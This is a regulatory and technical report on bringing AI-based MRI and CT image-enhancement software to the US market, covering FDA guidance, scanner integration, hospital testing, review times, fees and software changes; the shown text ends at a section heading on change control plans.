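The FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled software on 7 January 2025, after missing its own target of September 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). The agency received 48 submissions from the public on the draft, some of which questioned whether it should apply to all AI or only to more advanced kinds (Medmarc, *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*). The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026, but the FDA has made the final version a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed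 Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed it as a lower priority a year earlier.

Draft guidance has very little legal weight. Even final guidance does not bind companies, and the FDA marks this draft "not for implementation". A company may ignore it and satisfy the law in another way, but that would be risky. The FDA based the recommendations on its experience of reviewing AI devices, and reviewers can ask for any further information they need to evaluate a product. *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), written by device lawyers for FDA Law Blog, told companies to expect more work on design documentation.

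The company puts its documents into eSTAR, a free interactive PDF form that guides it through the submission. Companies must use eSTAR for all 510(k)s unless the FDA exempts them. The table shows the main recommendations in the draft and where the material goes.

| Subject | What the FDA recommends | Part of the submission |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Inputs, outputs, compatible scanners, users and place in the clinical workflow | Device description |
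| Model | Architecture, parameters, training method and any pre-trained model | Software description |
| Training data | Where, when and how the company collected, cleaned and labelled the data | Software description |
| Test data and results | Origin, independence from the training data, reference standard, results overall and by subgroup | Performance testing |
| Risks and monitoring | Risk analysis and, where appropriate, a plan for detecting a decline in performance | Risk management file |
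| Security | Threats, safeguards and security tests | Cybersecurity |
| Public summary | Use of AI, type of model, datasets, limitations and plans for updates | Administrative documentation |

The model description should be detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". Few research papers meet that standard. The company should also identify the data used to train any pre-trained model it uses, which could be difficult for a start-up that builds on another company's foundation model.

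The history of the data, often called its lineage, matters because a network can learn the wrong thing. If all the patients with a disease were scanned on the same machine, the network may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Test data should therefore generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The research group's two hospitals would not be enough, especially if the group also trained the network on their scans.

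The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) unless the special controls for that type of device include one. It may create such a control when it grants a De Novo request, or make monitoring a condition of a PMA.

The recommendations for the public summary would help outsiders more than anything else in the draft. They include reporting the size and source of the training and test datasets and explaining how the company kept the two separate. Companies may still leave out trade secrets, so the detailed model description would normally remain confidential.

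Parts of the draft are out of date because they cite sections of the old quality rule and cybersecurity guidance from 2023, both of which the FDA has since replaced.

### One requirement from start to finish

The start-up wants to tell hospitals that its software "works on images from three scanner makers". The table traces that claim through the file. The makers are called A, B and C, and all the numbers are invented.

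| Step | What the company writes or does |
|---|---|
| User need | Hospitals can use the software on brain scans from makers A, B and C |
| Requirement 1 | On each maker's listed scanners, noise falls by at least 20% and the contrast of small lesions by no more than 5% |
| Requirement 2 | The software refuses images from any other scanner and tells the user why |
| Risk | The network mistakes a faint lesion for noise on an unfamiliar type of image, and the radiologist misses it |
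| Safeguards | Training scans from all three makers; an automatic check of each file; the original image stays available |
| Verification | The company submits files from a fourth maker, files with no maker's name and files with unsupported settings, and the software must refuse them all |
| Performance test | The company measures noise and lesion contrast separately for each maker, on scans from new hospitals |
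| Labelling | A list of supported scanners and settings, with the results for each maker |

"Works on" is too vague to test, so the company replaces it with numbers. The company also needs the second requirement, because a hospital with a fourth maker's scanner will eventually send an image from it. Each entry has a reference number that links it to the others, so a reviewer can start from the risk and find the safeguard and the test that shows it works.

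Suppose the performance test includes 40 patients for each of three makers, A, B and C. The contrast of small lesions falls by 2% on A's images, 2% on B's and 9% on C's. The average drop is 4.3%, so the software would meet a 5% limit that applied only to the average across all patients. The company finds the problem with C's images because it set the limit for each maker separately.

It could retrain the network with more scans from maker C, but it would have to repeat the tests, preferably on new cases. It could also drop maker C, which would mean changing the requirement, the automatic check and the labelling, and losing some customers. A warning that small lesions may be less visible on C's images would be the cheapest solution, but also the weakest, since ISO 14971 ranks warnings last among risk controls.

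The company should also check whether the scanner is the cause. If all of C's scans came from one hospital, the cause could be that hospital's settings or patients. Three sites could meet the FDA's suggested minimum but still provide only one site per maker. To cover each combination of three makers and two magnetic field strengths at two hospitals, the company would need 12 sets of scans, although a hospital with several machines could supply more than one set.

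The company needs statistically conclusive results for each scanner maker only if it makes a specific performance claim about that maker's scanners. Listing compatible scanners probably doesn't count as such a claim, but advertising 20% less noise on each maker's machines probably does. Such an advertisement could therefore require a larger study.

The requirement still matters after sale. If maker B updates its image processing, its images may change in ways that affect the network, but the automatic check would still accept them because the scanner's name in the file is unchanged. To prevent this, the company could list approved scanner software versions as well as models, but it would then have to test new versions as B releases them.

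## How does the software connect to scanners made by other companies?

An entrant's software has to get its data from another company's scanner and deliver its results where radiologists will see them. It can run on the scanner's reconstruction computer, on a separate server that receives finished images, in the hospital's image archive, or on an AI platform connected to that archive. Software that runs closer to the scanner can use more data but depends more on the scanner maker.

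Scanners send finished images using DICOM, the standard format and protocol for storing and sending medical images. Practically every scanner and archive supports it. No format for raw measurements is as widely used.

### Three places to run

| | Scanner's reconstruction computer | Separate server | Archive or AI platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw measurements or images, as the scanner maker allows | Finished DICOM images | Finished DICOM images that the archive forwards |
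| Who must cooperate | Scanner maker and hospital | Hospital's MRI and IT staff | Hospital and the archive or platform company |
| What can break | Scanner updates; slow processing that delays images | Network faults; changed or missing information in the files | Wrong routing rules; late results; platform updates |
| Best suited to | Reconstruction and enhancement | Enhancement | Analysis |

AIRS Medical's SwiftMR uses the server route. According to the FDA's record of its July 2026 clearance, SwiftMR receives MRI images from the scanner or the archive, reduces their noise, sharpens them and sends them back to either one. It runs in the background, so the technologist scans as usual. The company says more than 1,700 hospitals and imaging centres use it, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AIRS Medical's SwiftMR cleared to work alongside OEM AI tools*.

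A DICOM file also has a header that records the scanner and its settings. *All-in-One Deep Learning Framework for MR Image Reconstruction* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that SwiftMR's algorithm reads several of these entries, including whether the scan was 2D or 3D and how the scanner sampled the data. If a scanner update changed one of those entries, the network could process a normal-looking image with the wrong settings.

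TeraRecon's Cardiac.Chambers.MR, which outlines the chambers of the heart, is an example of the third arrangement. Innolitics describes it as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, which connects to TeraRecon's viewer or to an archive. Such software depends on rules that route images to the right program. If a technologist renames a scan and the rule no longer matches, the program may never run, and nobody may notice. With enhancement software, a radiologist may also open the noisy originals before the processed images arrive.

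### What finished images leave out

The raw data in MRI are called k-space. They record how strongly each spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail, is present in the body's signal. The scanner measures k-space with several receiving coils at once, and each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. With d for the measured data and m for the true image, as before, Çukur and colleagues write:

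d = P F(C m)

C is the sensitivity of each coil, F is the Fourier transform, which converts an image into spatial frequencies, and P selects the points that the scanner measured.

For a slice of 256 by 256 points and 16 coils, a full measurement contains about 2.1 million numbers, two for each point from each coil. The finished image usually has 65,536, one per pixel. Many of the discarded numbers are redundant, but software that receives only the image cannot compare its output with the measurements. It must also work with whatever filtering, interpolation and brightness correction the scanner applied.

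Some corrections need the scanner's raw data. Head movement during a scan, for example, blurs every part of the finished image in a complicated way, so Ning, Brackenier and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline to Inline Without Pain*, used the raw data, called k-space, to correct for it.

In CT, the raw data are the X-ray measurements from each angle, called projections. A metal hip blocks some of the beams and causes streaks across the image. Software can identify and correct the affected measurements if it has the projections. With only the finished slices, it can make the streaks fainter but has to estimate what lies beneath them.

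Reconstruction software that runs outside the scanner can also miss corrections the scanner normally applies. Ning and colleagues found that images taken directly from their external server lacked the scanner's corrections for uneven brightness and geometric distortion. They solved this by feeding the images back into the scanner's processing just before the correction steps.

An entrant may need raw data for development even if its product never uses them. Jeong and colleagues, who work for AIRS Medical, collected about 150,000 raw MRI (k-space) datasets from Siemens, GE and Philips scanners. They degraded the raw data to imitate faster scans, reconstructed ordinary images from the degraded data and trained the network on those images. The finished product therefore needs only DICOM files, but the company first had to find hospitals that could export the raw data.

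### Raw data formats and Open Recon

Each scanner maker has its own raw data format, which *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes as a significant obstacle to consistent reconstruction. The main open alternative is ISMRMRD, named after the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine. Converters can turn Siemens, GE and Philips data into this format, and some of the makers' newer systems use it directly.

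Conversion can still lose information. Ning and colleagues report that the standard tool for Siemens scanners transfers only some of the header by default. They added the missing entries their programs needed and could then run three existing reconstruction programs after changing less than 0.2% of the code. However, they tested the published version on only one generation of Siemens software and warn that other generations may need adjustments.

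Siemens' Open Recon lets other companies' code run on the scanner. The outside program runs in a container on the reconstruction computer, according to Siemens Healthineers' *Open Recon* (2022), a guide for US users. Siemens' service staff install the program, and the technologist selects it from a menu when setting up a scan.

Hospitals can use outside code on a Siemens scanner for diagnosis only if Siemens has signed and released it for clinical use. The output of any other code, such as a researcher's, is automatically labelled "not for diagnostic use", according to Siemens Healthineers' *Open MAGNETOM Community*. In the United States, the outside company also needs its own FDA authorisation. The FDA's December 2025 clearance of ten Siemens scanner models lists the Open Recon 2.0 platform among their features, but does not cover the programs that run on it.

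Subtle Medical's SubtleMR joined Siemens's Open Recon interface in 2022 (Fischer, 2022, *Siemens brings Subtle Medical's MR post-processing AI to Open Recon interface*). Subtle Medical named three compatible scanner models and one software version, so the integration initially covered only part of Siemens's range. SubtleMR still enhances images when it runs on the reconstruction computer, so running there doesn't necessarily mean that a program uses k-space.

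Outside programs can slow the scanner down. Siemens says it cannot guarantee how long they will take and advises against using them when timing is critical, for example during interventions. If a hospital copies a scan protocol to a scanner that lacks the program, the Open Recon setting changes to "None", and the radiologist may get a fast, noisy scan that the program has not cleaned up.

Ning and colleagues list Orchestra Live and GyroTools as comparable options for GE and Philips scanners. Research projects that cover several makers still do much of their reconstruction away from the scanner. *An Open‐Source, Reproducible MRI Data Acquisition and Reconstruction Workflow Using Pulseq* reconstructed every maker's data offline and used on-scanner reconstruction for only one maker. GE or Philips may agree to clinical integration under private contracts, but an entrant cannot plan on that before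 it has a contract.

Outside developers sometimes prefer to keep the scanner maker's reconstruction. In *A Modular Hybrid Framework for CEST MRI Development and Clinical Translation*, Freudensprung, Rajput and colleagues (2026) kept Siemens' reconstruction for an experimental scan that maps tissue chemistry, because its quality let them cover the whole brain at high resolution. Their neural networks then processed the finished images on the scanner. Researchers can install a new network by copying a file, though so far only on Siemens machines.

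### Compatibility as regulatory work

An entrant that lists compatible scanners in its labelling must support the list with tests. SwiftMR's indications list seven magnetic field strengths, from 0.25 to 3 tesla. Its test images came from seven makers' scanners and covered four areas of the body and seven kinds of scan. Multiplying these numbers gives 1,372 combinations. Most of them don't exist, because no maker sells scanners at every field strength, but there are still too many to test each one thoroughly.

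AIRS Medical therefore set one target for the whole dataset. At the lowest noise-reduction setting, the signal-to-noise ratio had to rise by at least 40% in at least 90% of the data. SwiftMR passed, but it could have done so even if every image from one manufacturer's scanners had fallen short of 40%, provided those images made up less than a tenth of the data.

The same problem affects images that a scanner maker's AI has already cleaned up. These images made up 18.8% of the data in the FDA's record of SwiftMR's March 2026 clearance. If all the permitted failures were in this group, more than half of its images would have missed the target. AIRS Medical also checked compatibility with such images and reported no harm to performance or anatomical accuracy, but the public summary gives no figures. Hospitals are likely to combine the two kinds of software. AuntMinnie reports an example from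 the company in which SwiftMR cut a routine brain examination from 15 to 9 minutes on a GE scanner already using AIR Recon DL.

Scanner updates create more work for an entrant because they can change the data its network receives. Siemens' December 2025 software included a modified AI reconstruction network that reduced false bands in a common type of scan. Another version, which the FDA cleared for some of the same scanners in July 2026, extended AI reconstruction to more types of scan. An entrant should scan the same phantoms and volunteers before and after an update, run both sets through its network and compare the results.

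The July 2026 record also covers Siemens' Open Sequence Framework, which lets another company's application control how the scanner collects data and then reconstruct the images on an external computer. The other company is responsible for safety, diagnostic image quality and compatibility with each scanner and field strength in the application's clearance. Siemens checks that the FDA has authorised the application before enabling it.

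These terms do not cover Open Recon, although the division there is probably similar. With a DICOM server, the two companies may have no agreement, and the scanner maker may not know that the hospital uses the entrant's product. Only the hospital is then in contact with both companies, so it should tell the entrant about a scanner update before installing it.

### Scanners the network has never seen

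A network can perform worse on a new scanner, and tests on familiar data will not reveal it. Mai and colleagues list this among four types of failure that recur in research on brain MRI reconstruction.

Jeong and colleagues trained their network on data from Siemens, GE and Philips scanners, then tested it on DICOM images from three other makers' scanners. They reported a marked improvement in image quality on all three, which suggests that the network had learned something more general than the characteristics of the original scanners. This may be because they had simulated many combinations of scan settings, filters and corrections for the training data.

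The study has important limits. The developers evaluated their own product on scans from volunteers, and they judged image quality without testing whether radiologists could still find disease.

The training data for the enhancement network in SwiftMR's later FDA submission came from 30,400 cases at South Korean institutions, all scanned on Siemens, GE or Philips machines, but the test data also included scans from Canon, Esaote, Fonar and Fujifilm machines. The public noise and sharpness results are not broken down by maker. AIRS Medical did analyse makers separately for a new function that crops unwanted tissue from some images, but it had only 78 examinations from eight makers, an average of fewer than ten each.

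### From scanner to archive

Suppose the start-up from the earlier sections has FDA clearance for its brain MRI network and sells it to a hospital. The network runs on a hospital server, so the start-up does not need a contract with the scanner maker.

1. The hospital creates faster versions of its brain protocols and keeps the routine ones. Siemens Healthineers' *Open Recon SubtleMR Integration Job Aid* (2022) recommends a similar arrangement for SubtleMR, with renamed copies listed below the routine scans.
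2. The technologist runs the fast scan. The scanner reconstructs the image, applies its own corrections and sends the DICOM files to both the archive and the server.
3. The server compares each header with the list of supported scanners and scan types, and refuses anything else.
4. The network removes noise. The server saves the result as a new series in the same examination, with its own identifier, a clear name such as "T2 denoised" and a header entry that marks the images as derived.
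5. The server sends the new series to the archive, and the radiologist opens it beside the original.

In the job aid, one brain scan takes 3 minutes 37 seconds when the scanner measures everything twice and averages the results, but 1 minute 52 seconds when it measures once. Averaging partly cancels out random noise, so without it SNR falls to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its original value. The software has to raise SNR by 41% to restore the old level, which is almost exactly SwiftMR's 40% target. However, the liver studies showed that restoring SNR does not necessarily make small lesions visible again.

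With both series in the archive, a radiologist can check whether the network has added or removed a suspicious spot. But as with GE's paired images, the comparison cannot reveal a lesion that the fast scan failed to capture. If the server fails, the hospital may be left with images too noisy to read, so technologists need to know when to return to the routine protocol.

Even a well-designed connection occasionally loses a series. Ning and colleagues reviewed 480 research examinations in which an external server produced motion-corrected images. The archive had both the corrected and uncorrected images for 476 of them. In the other four, the scanner requested the corrected images before the server had finished. At that rate, a hospital with 20 such scans a day would lose a corrected series about once every six days.

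### What the hospital should test

FDA clearance shows that the product worked on the company's test data, but it may not work with a particular hospital's scanners, protocols and network. Siemens advises users to run test scans with an FDA-cleared Open Recon program before relying on it for time-critical imaging, mainly to check its speed. A hospital should also test that the software works with its own scanners, protocols and network before using it on patients.

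| Test | What the hospital does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Compares every scanner, software version and protocol with the product's labelling | An unlisted version or type of scan |
| Transfer | Sends each protocol through the whole chain, along with some unsupported scans | A missing slice, a wrong name or orientation, or an unsupported scan that comes back processed |
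| Phantom | Measures distances and faint objects before and after processing | Changed distances or lost objects |
| Patients | Runs the routine scan and the processed fast scan on the same patients, and has radiologists read them separately | A lesion visible only on the routine scan, or an invented one |
| Heavy use | Sends a busy hour's scans at once | Processed images that arrive after the radiologist has finished |
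| Failure | Disconnects the server | Lost originals, or no warning to staff |

The patient test matters most because, as Mai and colleagues calculated, losing a small stroke hardly changes the usual image scores. The test should include patients with small, faint lesions, since normal brains have no lesions for the network to erase. But a local test can find only fairly common failures. If the radiologists check 30 lesions and all of them remain visible after processing, the true rate of loss could still be almost 10%.

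The phantom scans should use the hospital's own clinical protocols. Research groups have developed standard tests that run on several makers' scanners. *Automated, open-source, vendor-independent quality assurance protocol based on the Pulseq framework* describes one that reconstructs the raw data from every scanner with the same open software, which makes the machines easier to compare. But this test bypasses the maker's own image processing, so it cannot show how the denoising network will handle the images the scanner normally produces.

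After an update to the entrant's software, the hospital can reprocess a saved set of scans and compare the results with the old ones. This does not work for a scanner update, because the saved images come from the old scanner software. The hospital has to make new scans, first of the phantom and then of a few patients, before it routinely uses the fast protocols again.

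## How long does a submission take, and what does it cost?

A company that sends the FDA a 510(k) for an imaging product can expect to wait about five months for a decision. FDA reviewers use roughly half of that time, and the company uses the other half to answer their questions. The fees are $42,438 in the first year, or $20,948 for a small business, but tests and salaries usually cost much more.

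### A 510(k) by date

Suppose the start-up with the noise-removing network wants the FDA's opinion of its test plan before paying for the tests. It first sends the agency a Pre-Submission, an optional set of written questions and one kind of Q-Submission. The dates in the table are fictional, but the intervals are typical of radiology.

| Date | Step | FDA review clock |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2027 | The start-up sends its Pre-Submission | Not running |
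| 8 March | The FDA answers in writing | Not running |
| 15 March | The two sides meet | Not running |
| 1 September | The start-up sends the 510(k) | Starts |
| 16 September | The FDA accepts the file for review | Day 15 |
| 22 October | The FDA asks for more information, and the hold begins | Stops at day 51 |
| 18 January 2028 | The start-up answers | Restarts |
| 24 February | The FDA clears the software | Day 88 |

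In the September acceptance check, the FDA looks only at whether the file is complete. If something is missing, the start-up has to supply it, and the review clock restarts on the day the FDA receives it.

The FDA aims to tell the company by day 60 how the review is going. Reviewers can settle minor questions by email or telephone without pausing the review. If they need something substantial, such as separate results for each scanner maker, they send a formal request and put the submission on hold. The company generally has up to 180 days to reply. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review, not counting time on hold.

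In this example, the FDA and the start-up each use 88 days, so the total time to decision is 176 days. Almost 14 months pass between the first questions and clearance, although the start-up spends nearly six of them running its tests and preparing the 510(k).

### Radiology's review times

The FDA counts "FDA days" only while a submission is under review, so it can meet its 90-day goal even if the company waits much longer for a decision. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports both FDA days and total waiting time for each review office. The table shows the figures for the Office of Radiological Health as of 30 June 2026, grouped by the fiscal year in which the FDA received the submission (fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024). These figures include scanners and other equipment, as the report does not list AI software separately.

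| | Radiology, 2023 | Radiology, 2024 | Radiology, 2025 | All devices, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k)s accepted for review | 476 | 455 | 497 | 3,867 |
| Failed the first acceptance check | 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Average review cycles | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Average FDA days | 71.5 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Average company days | 63.5 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| Average total days | 135.0 | 141.9 | 149.8 | 141.2 |
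| Decisions that were refusals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

Radiology reviewers decided all 461 completed 2025 submissions within 90 FDA days. They tend to use most of the time they have, since about 60% of the decisions took 85 days or more. Total time varied much more, with a fifth of companies getting a decision within 86 days and another fifth waiting at least 231.

The report does not give the share of submissions the FDA put on hold, but its figures for 2025 imply that it was between about 80% and 82%. Every hold adds a review cycle, so an average of 1.82 cycles means that at most 82% of submissions had a hold. About 80% of companies spent at least eight days answering questions, which they could do only during a hold. Company time averaged 71.9 days across all submissions, or nearly three months for each submission with a hold, so a company should plan for a hold of that length.

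The FDA rarely refuses a submission. Of the 490 closed radiology submissions from 2025, it found only five not substantially equivalent. Companies withdrew another 18, and the FDA deleted 11, which it does when a company fails to respond. Altogether, 34 submissions, or about 7%, ended without clearance. Some companies probably withdrew because they expected a refusal.

Analysts at the investment bank BTIG found a somewhat longer average for all devices, about 156 days for 510(k)s cleared in the first half of 2026, which was seven or eight days more than a year earlier (MedTech Dive, 2026). This average is not directly comparable with the FDA's, because BTIG grouped submissions by decision date and the FDA groups them by date of receipt.

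The FDA and the device industry also share a goal for the average total time, including the company's days. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, this was the only review goal they are known to have missed for submissions received in fiscal 2024. The FDA removes the fastest 2% and slowest 2% of submissions before calculating the average, so a few extreme cases do not explain the miss.

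### What the 2025 staff cuts did

The FDA cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and now wants to hire more than 2,000 people, according to MedTech Dive. Remaining staff in its device center have had heavy workloads, and colleagues have continued to leave. In October 2026, senior device officials told a conference that they were focusing on recruitment (RAPS, *Tarver*, 2026).

The cuts have not caused a large slowdown in 510(k) reviews. Across all devices, the average total time was 143.6 days for fiscal 2024 submissions and 141.2 days for fiscal 2025 submissions. The 2025 average will probably rise by a few days, because 98 submissions from that year were still open in June 2026 and had waited at least nine months. BTIG's figures also suggest a delay of about a week.

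Radiology has slowed more steadily, but the trend began before the cuts. Its average total time rose by seven days between the 2023 and 2024 submissions and by another eight days in 2025. The FDA had decided most of the 2023 and 2024 submissions before the cuts. Companies' response times accounted for more than half of the increase in both years. The FDA also received about 12% more 510(k)s in fiscal 2025 than the year before, which would have put pressure on even a full staff.

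The cuts may have affected the device center's policy work more than its reviews. It authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 in 2024, but published fewer policy documents, according to MedTech Dive. AI companies are still waiting for final versions of documents such as the 2025 draft guidance on AI devices.

### De Novo requests

A De Novo request follows similar steps, with an acceptance check, a review, usually a hold and then a decision. The FDA aims to decide within 150 FDA days instead of 90.

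Few imaging companies take this route. The radiology office accepted only 11 requests in fiscal 2023 to 2025, and their total time averaged about 255 days. Clairity's Allix5 was fairly typical at 266 days. The FDA granted five of the 11, declined one and deleted two, and companies withdrew the other three.

Eleven requests are too few for a reliable success rate, but the figures for all devices are similar. By June 2026, the FDA had closed 50 requests from fiscal 2025 and granted 28 of them. A company choosing between a narrower claim that fits an existing class and a broader one that needs a De Novo grant should therefore consider the risk of failure as well as the extra three or four months.

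### The fees

The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists the fees for fiscal 2027, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee for each main type of application.

| | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 |
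| Annual registration | $13,785 | $13,785 |
| **First year with one 510(k)** | **$42,438** | **$20,948** |
| **First year with one De Novo request** | **$204,805** | **$61,540** |

The registration fee makes up about two-thirds of the total fees a small business pays for a 510(k). The FDA can waive it for some small businesses in financial hardship, but not the first time they register. The registration fee rose 21% from fiscal 2026, while the 510(k) fee rose 10%.

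Companies must pay the application fee for every new 510(k), including the shorter types they use for some changes to their own products. A company that updates its software often may therefore pay the fee several times, unless the changes need no new submission.

A company that doesn't know which class its product belongs to can file a 513(g) request, which asks the FDA for a formal written opinion and costs $8,596 or $4,298. A Pre-Submission currently has no fee.

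### Why the fees are the smaller part

Companies seldom publish what they spend on testing and paperwork, so any estimate of the full cost depends heavily on assumptions. The table shows an illustrative budget for a company's first CADe product, with a reader study the same size as Therapixel's study of 3D mammograms. The prices, hours and staff numbers are assumptions, not figures from real companies.

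| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three people for one year at $200,000 each, including overheads | $600,000 |
| Readers | 20 radiologists read 240 cases twice, at 4 minutes per reading and $300 an hour | $192,000 |
| Reference standard | Three radiologists review 1,000 scans, at 5 minutes per scan and $300 an hour | $75,000 |
| Test scans | 1,000 scans at $50 each | $50,000 |
| Consultants | 300 hours at $300 an hour | $90,000 |
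| Total before fees | | $1,007,000 |

The standard first-year fees would add about 4% to this budget, and the small-business fees about 2%. If every item in the budget cost only a quarter as much, the standard fees would still be only 14% of the total including fees. The conclusion that fees are the smaller part of the cost is therefore much more certain than the $1 million figure.

Salaries are the largest item and the hardest to estimate. A careful company would test its software, protect it against hackers and keep records even if the FDA did not exist, so regulation causes only part of the cost. On the other hand, the budget leaves out failed studies, negotiations with hospitals and maintaining the quality system after clearance. An enhancement product like the start-up's might not need the $192,000 reader study.

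Waiting also costs money. If the start-up has five employees who each cost $200,000 a year, it spends about $2,740 a day. Radiology's average wait of 150 days would then cost about $411,000, nearly ten times the standard fees. The average has grown by 15 days since fiscal 2023, and those days alone would cost about $41,000, almost as much as the fees. Not all of this money is wasted, because employees can work on the next version or look for customers in the meantime. But a company without another product has no sales until clearance. BTIG analyst Ryan Zimmerman told clients that timing matters particularly to smaller companies because it determines how long their money has to last.

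### Do Pre-Submissions help?

A Pre-Submission is most useful before an expensive study. If the FDA objects to the reference standard or the choice of readers after the study budgeted above, the company may have to pay for much of it again. The FDA does not promise to clear the product, but it intends to stand by its advice unless the company changes its plans or an important new safety issue emerges.

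The FDA's radiology office gave written feedback on 328 Pre-Submissions from fiscal 2025, after an average of 61 days, and missed its deadline for only two. It held a meeting in 214 cases. A company that sends its questions while it is still developing the software may lose little or no time.

It is less clear whether Pre-Submissions prevent holds. Radiology companies sent 340 in fiscal 2025, up from 270 two years earlier, yet the average number of review cycles rose over the same period. Companies with unusual or difficult products probably ask for advice more often, so these figures don't show that the advice fails. The FDA's performance figures don't allow a fair test, which would compare similar products with and without a Pre-Submission.

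### Accredited outside reviewers

Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to accredit outside organisations to do the main review of a 510(k). The organisation recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to make the final one. The company submitting the device pays the organisation's fee instead of the FDA's 510(k) fee.

Eligibility for outside review depends on the product code. The FDA's Product Classification database shows whether each code is eligible, so a company with an LLZ or QIH product, for example, should check there before approaching a reviewer.

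The programme is small and does not appear to save much time. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* counts 67 submissions in fiscal 2025, less than 2% of all accepted 510(k)s. Two organisations handled 65 of them.

| Fiscal 2025, all devices | Outside reviewer | FDA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 67 | 3,867 |
| Average days with the FDA | 41 | 76 |
| Average total days | 141 | 141 |
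| Decisions that were refusals | 4 of 55 | 143 of 3,377 |

Outside reviewers took an average of 74 days to send a file to the FDA, including the time companies needed to correct problems. This used up the time saved at the agency. The FDA met its 30-day deadline for only 71% of these decisions, down from 87% in fiscal 2023. Files sent to outside reviewers and files sent directly to the FDA may cover different kinds of device, so an imaging product could still get a decision sooner through an outside reviewer. A company can ask the reviewer how long its recent imaging reviews took, including the time at the FDA.

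A recommendation from an outside reviewer doesn't guarantee clearance either. In fiscal 2025, the reviewers recommended clearance for every completed submission, but the FDA refused four. In its September 2026 report *Medical Devices*, Congress's audit office, the GAO, called on the FDA to strengthen its policies for auditing these reviewers.

### The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032

The FDA negotiates its fees and review goals with the device industry every five years, and Congress then has to pass them into law. The current agreement ends on 30 September 2027. The FDA is taking comments on a draft of the next one until the end of 2026 and plans to send the final package to Congress in January, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*.

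The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032* sets a goal of 128 days for the average total time for 510(k)s received in fiscal 2028. The goal falls by four days a year, to 112 days in fiscal 2032. Even that may be looser than the goal for fiscal 2027, which the current agreement allows to be as low as 108 days if the FDA meets certain targets. RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* (2026) reports that, according to FDA officials, the new agreement aims for more consistent reviews rather than shorter timelines than the current one.

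The goal of 112 total days applies to all devices together, but radiology shows how hard it could be to reach. If radiology reviewers continue to take 78 days, companies would have to cut their own average from 72 days to 34. They could answer more quickly or send more complete submissions, which would lead to fewer holds. The FDA could help by asking for less or by making its expectations clearer in advance.

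The change most likely to help a small company is a new "Focused Follow-Up" Pre-Submission, which the FDA would introduce by 30 December 2027. The agency intends to answer these within 45 days instead of 70. The start-up could use one to check a revised test plan after its first meeting. A company could also ask for a supervisor's review if new advice contradicted earlier advice.

However, Pre-Submissions would no longer be free. *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says that companies would pay a fee and get it back as a credit when they apply to market the product. A start-up that asked for advice and then abandoned its product would presumably lose the money.

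For De Novo requests, Innolitics lists an introductory meeting within the first 30 FDA days and a goal of deciding 90% of requests within 150 FDA days. The meeting would be new, but the FDA's August 2026 performance report already includes the 90% goal for fiscal 2027. Neither would limit how long a request can stay on hold. Time on hold made up more than half of the total time for radiology's three De Novo requests from fiscal 2025.

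## When can a company change its software or add a product without a new submission?

A company can fix faults, close security holes and make many other changes to cleared software without asking the FDA first. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has already authorised the change as part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). New detection, diagnosis and triage products have no comparable shortcut. In October 2025 the imaging company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to create one for companies that already had a clearance, and the agency refused on 1 April 2026.

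### Changes to a cleared product

Section 807.81 of the FDA's regulations requires a new 510(k) when a company makes a major change to the intended use of a product already on sale, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a company will probably have to file if it changes its software to significantly improve clinical results or to reduce a known risk.

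The company decides for itself whether a change requires a new submission. It considers what the change is meant to do, then looks for new risks and side effects. Upgrading the operating system, for instance, can affect parts of the program that the company didn't mean to change. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity doesn't require a submission, but the company has to document its reasons, according to the National Law Review. A change that significantly affects clinical performance does require a 510(k), as RegDesk explains. FDA investigators can ask to see the company's records, and a company that wrongly decides not to file is selling the changed version illegally.

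The table applies these rules to the start-up's noise-removing network for brain MRI.

| Change | New 510(k)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a security flaw in an open-source library | No, if it does nothing else | It only strengthens cybersecurity |
| Correction of a bug that gives processed images the wrong name | Probably not | It restores the original specification |
| Faster code that produces identical images | Probably not | Clinical performance stays the same |
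| Retraining to preserve small lesions better | Yes | The company intends a significant improvement |
| Support for another maker's scanners | Probably | The network might erase lesions on unfamiliar images |
| Marks on possible tumours | Yes | The intended use changes |

These rules suit retraining poorly because a company can seldom rule out in advance a significant effect on safety or effectiveness. Retraining can change every parameter in the network, and a version that is better on average may be worse for some patients. If every retraining requires a new 510(k) and a wait of about five months, the company has a reason to leave an outdated network in use.

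### The three parts of a PCCP

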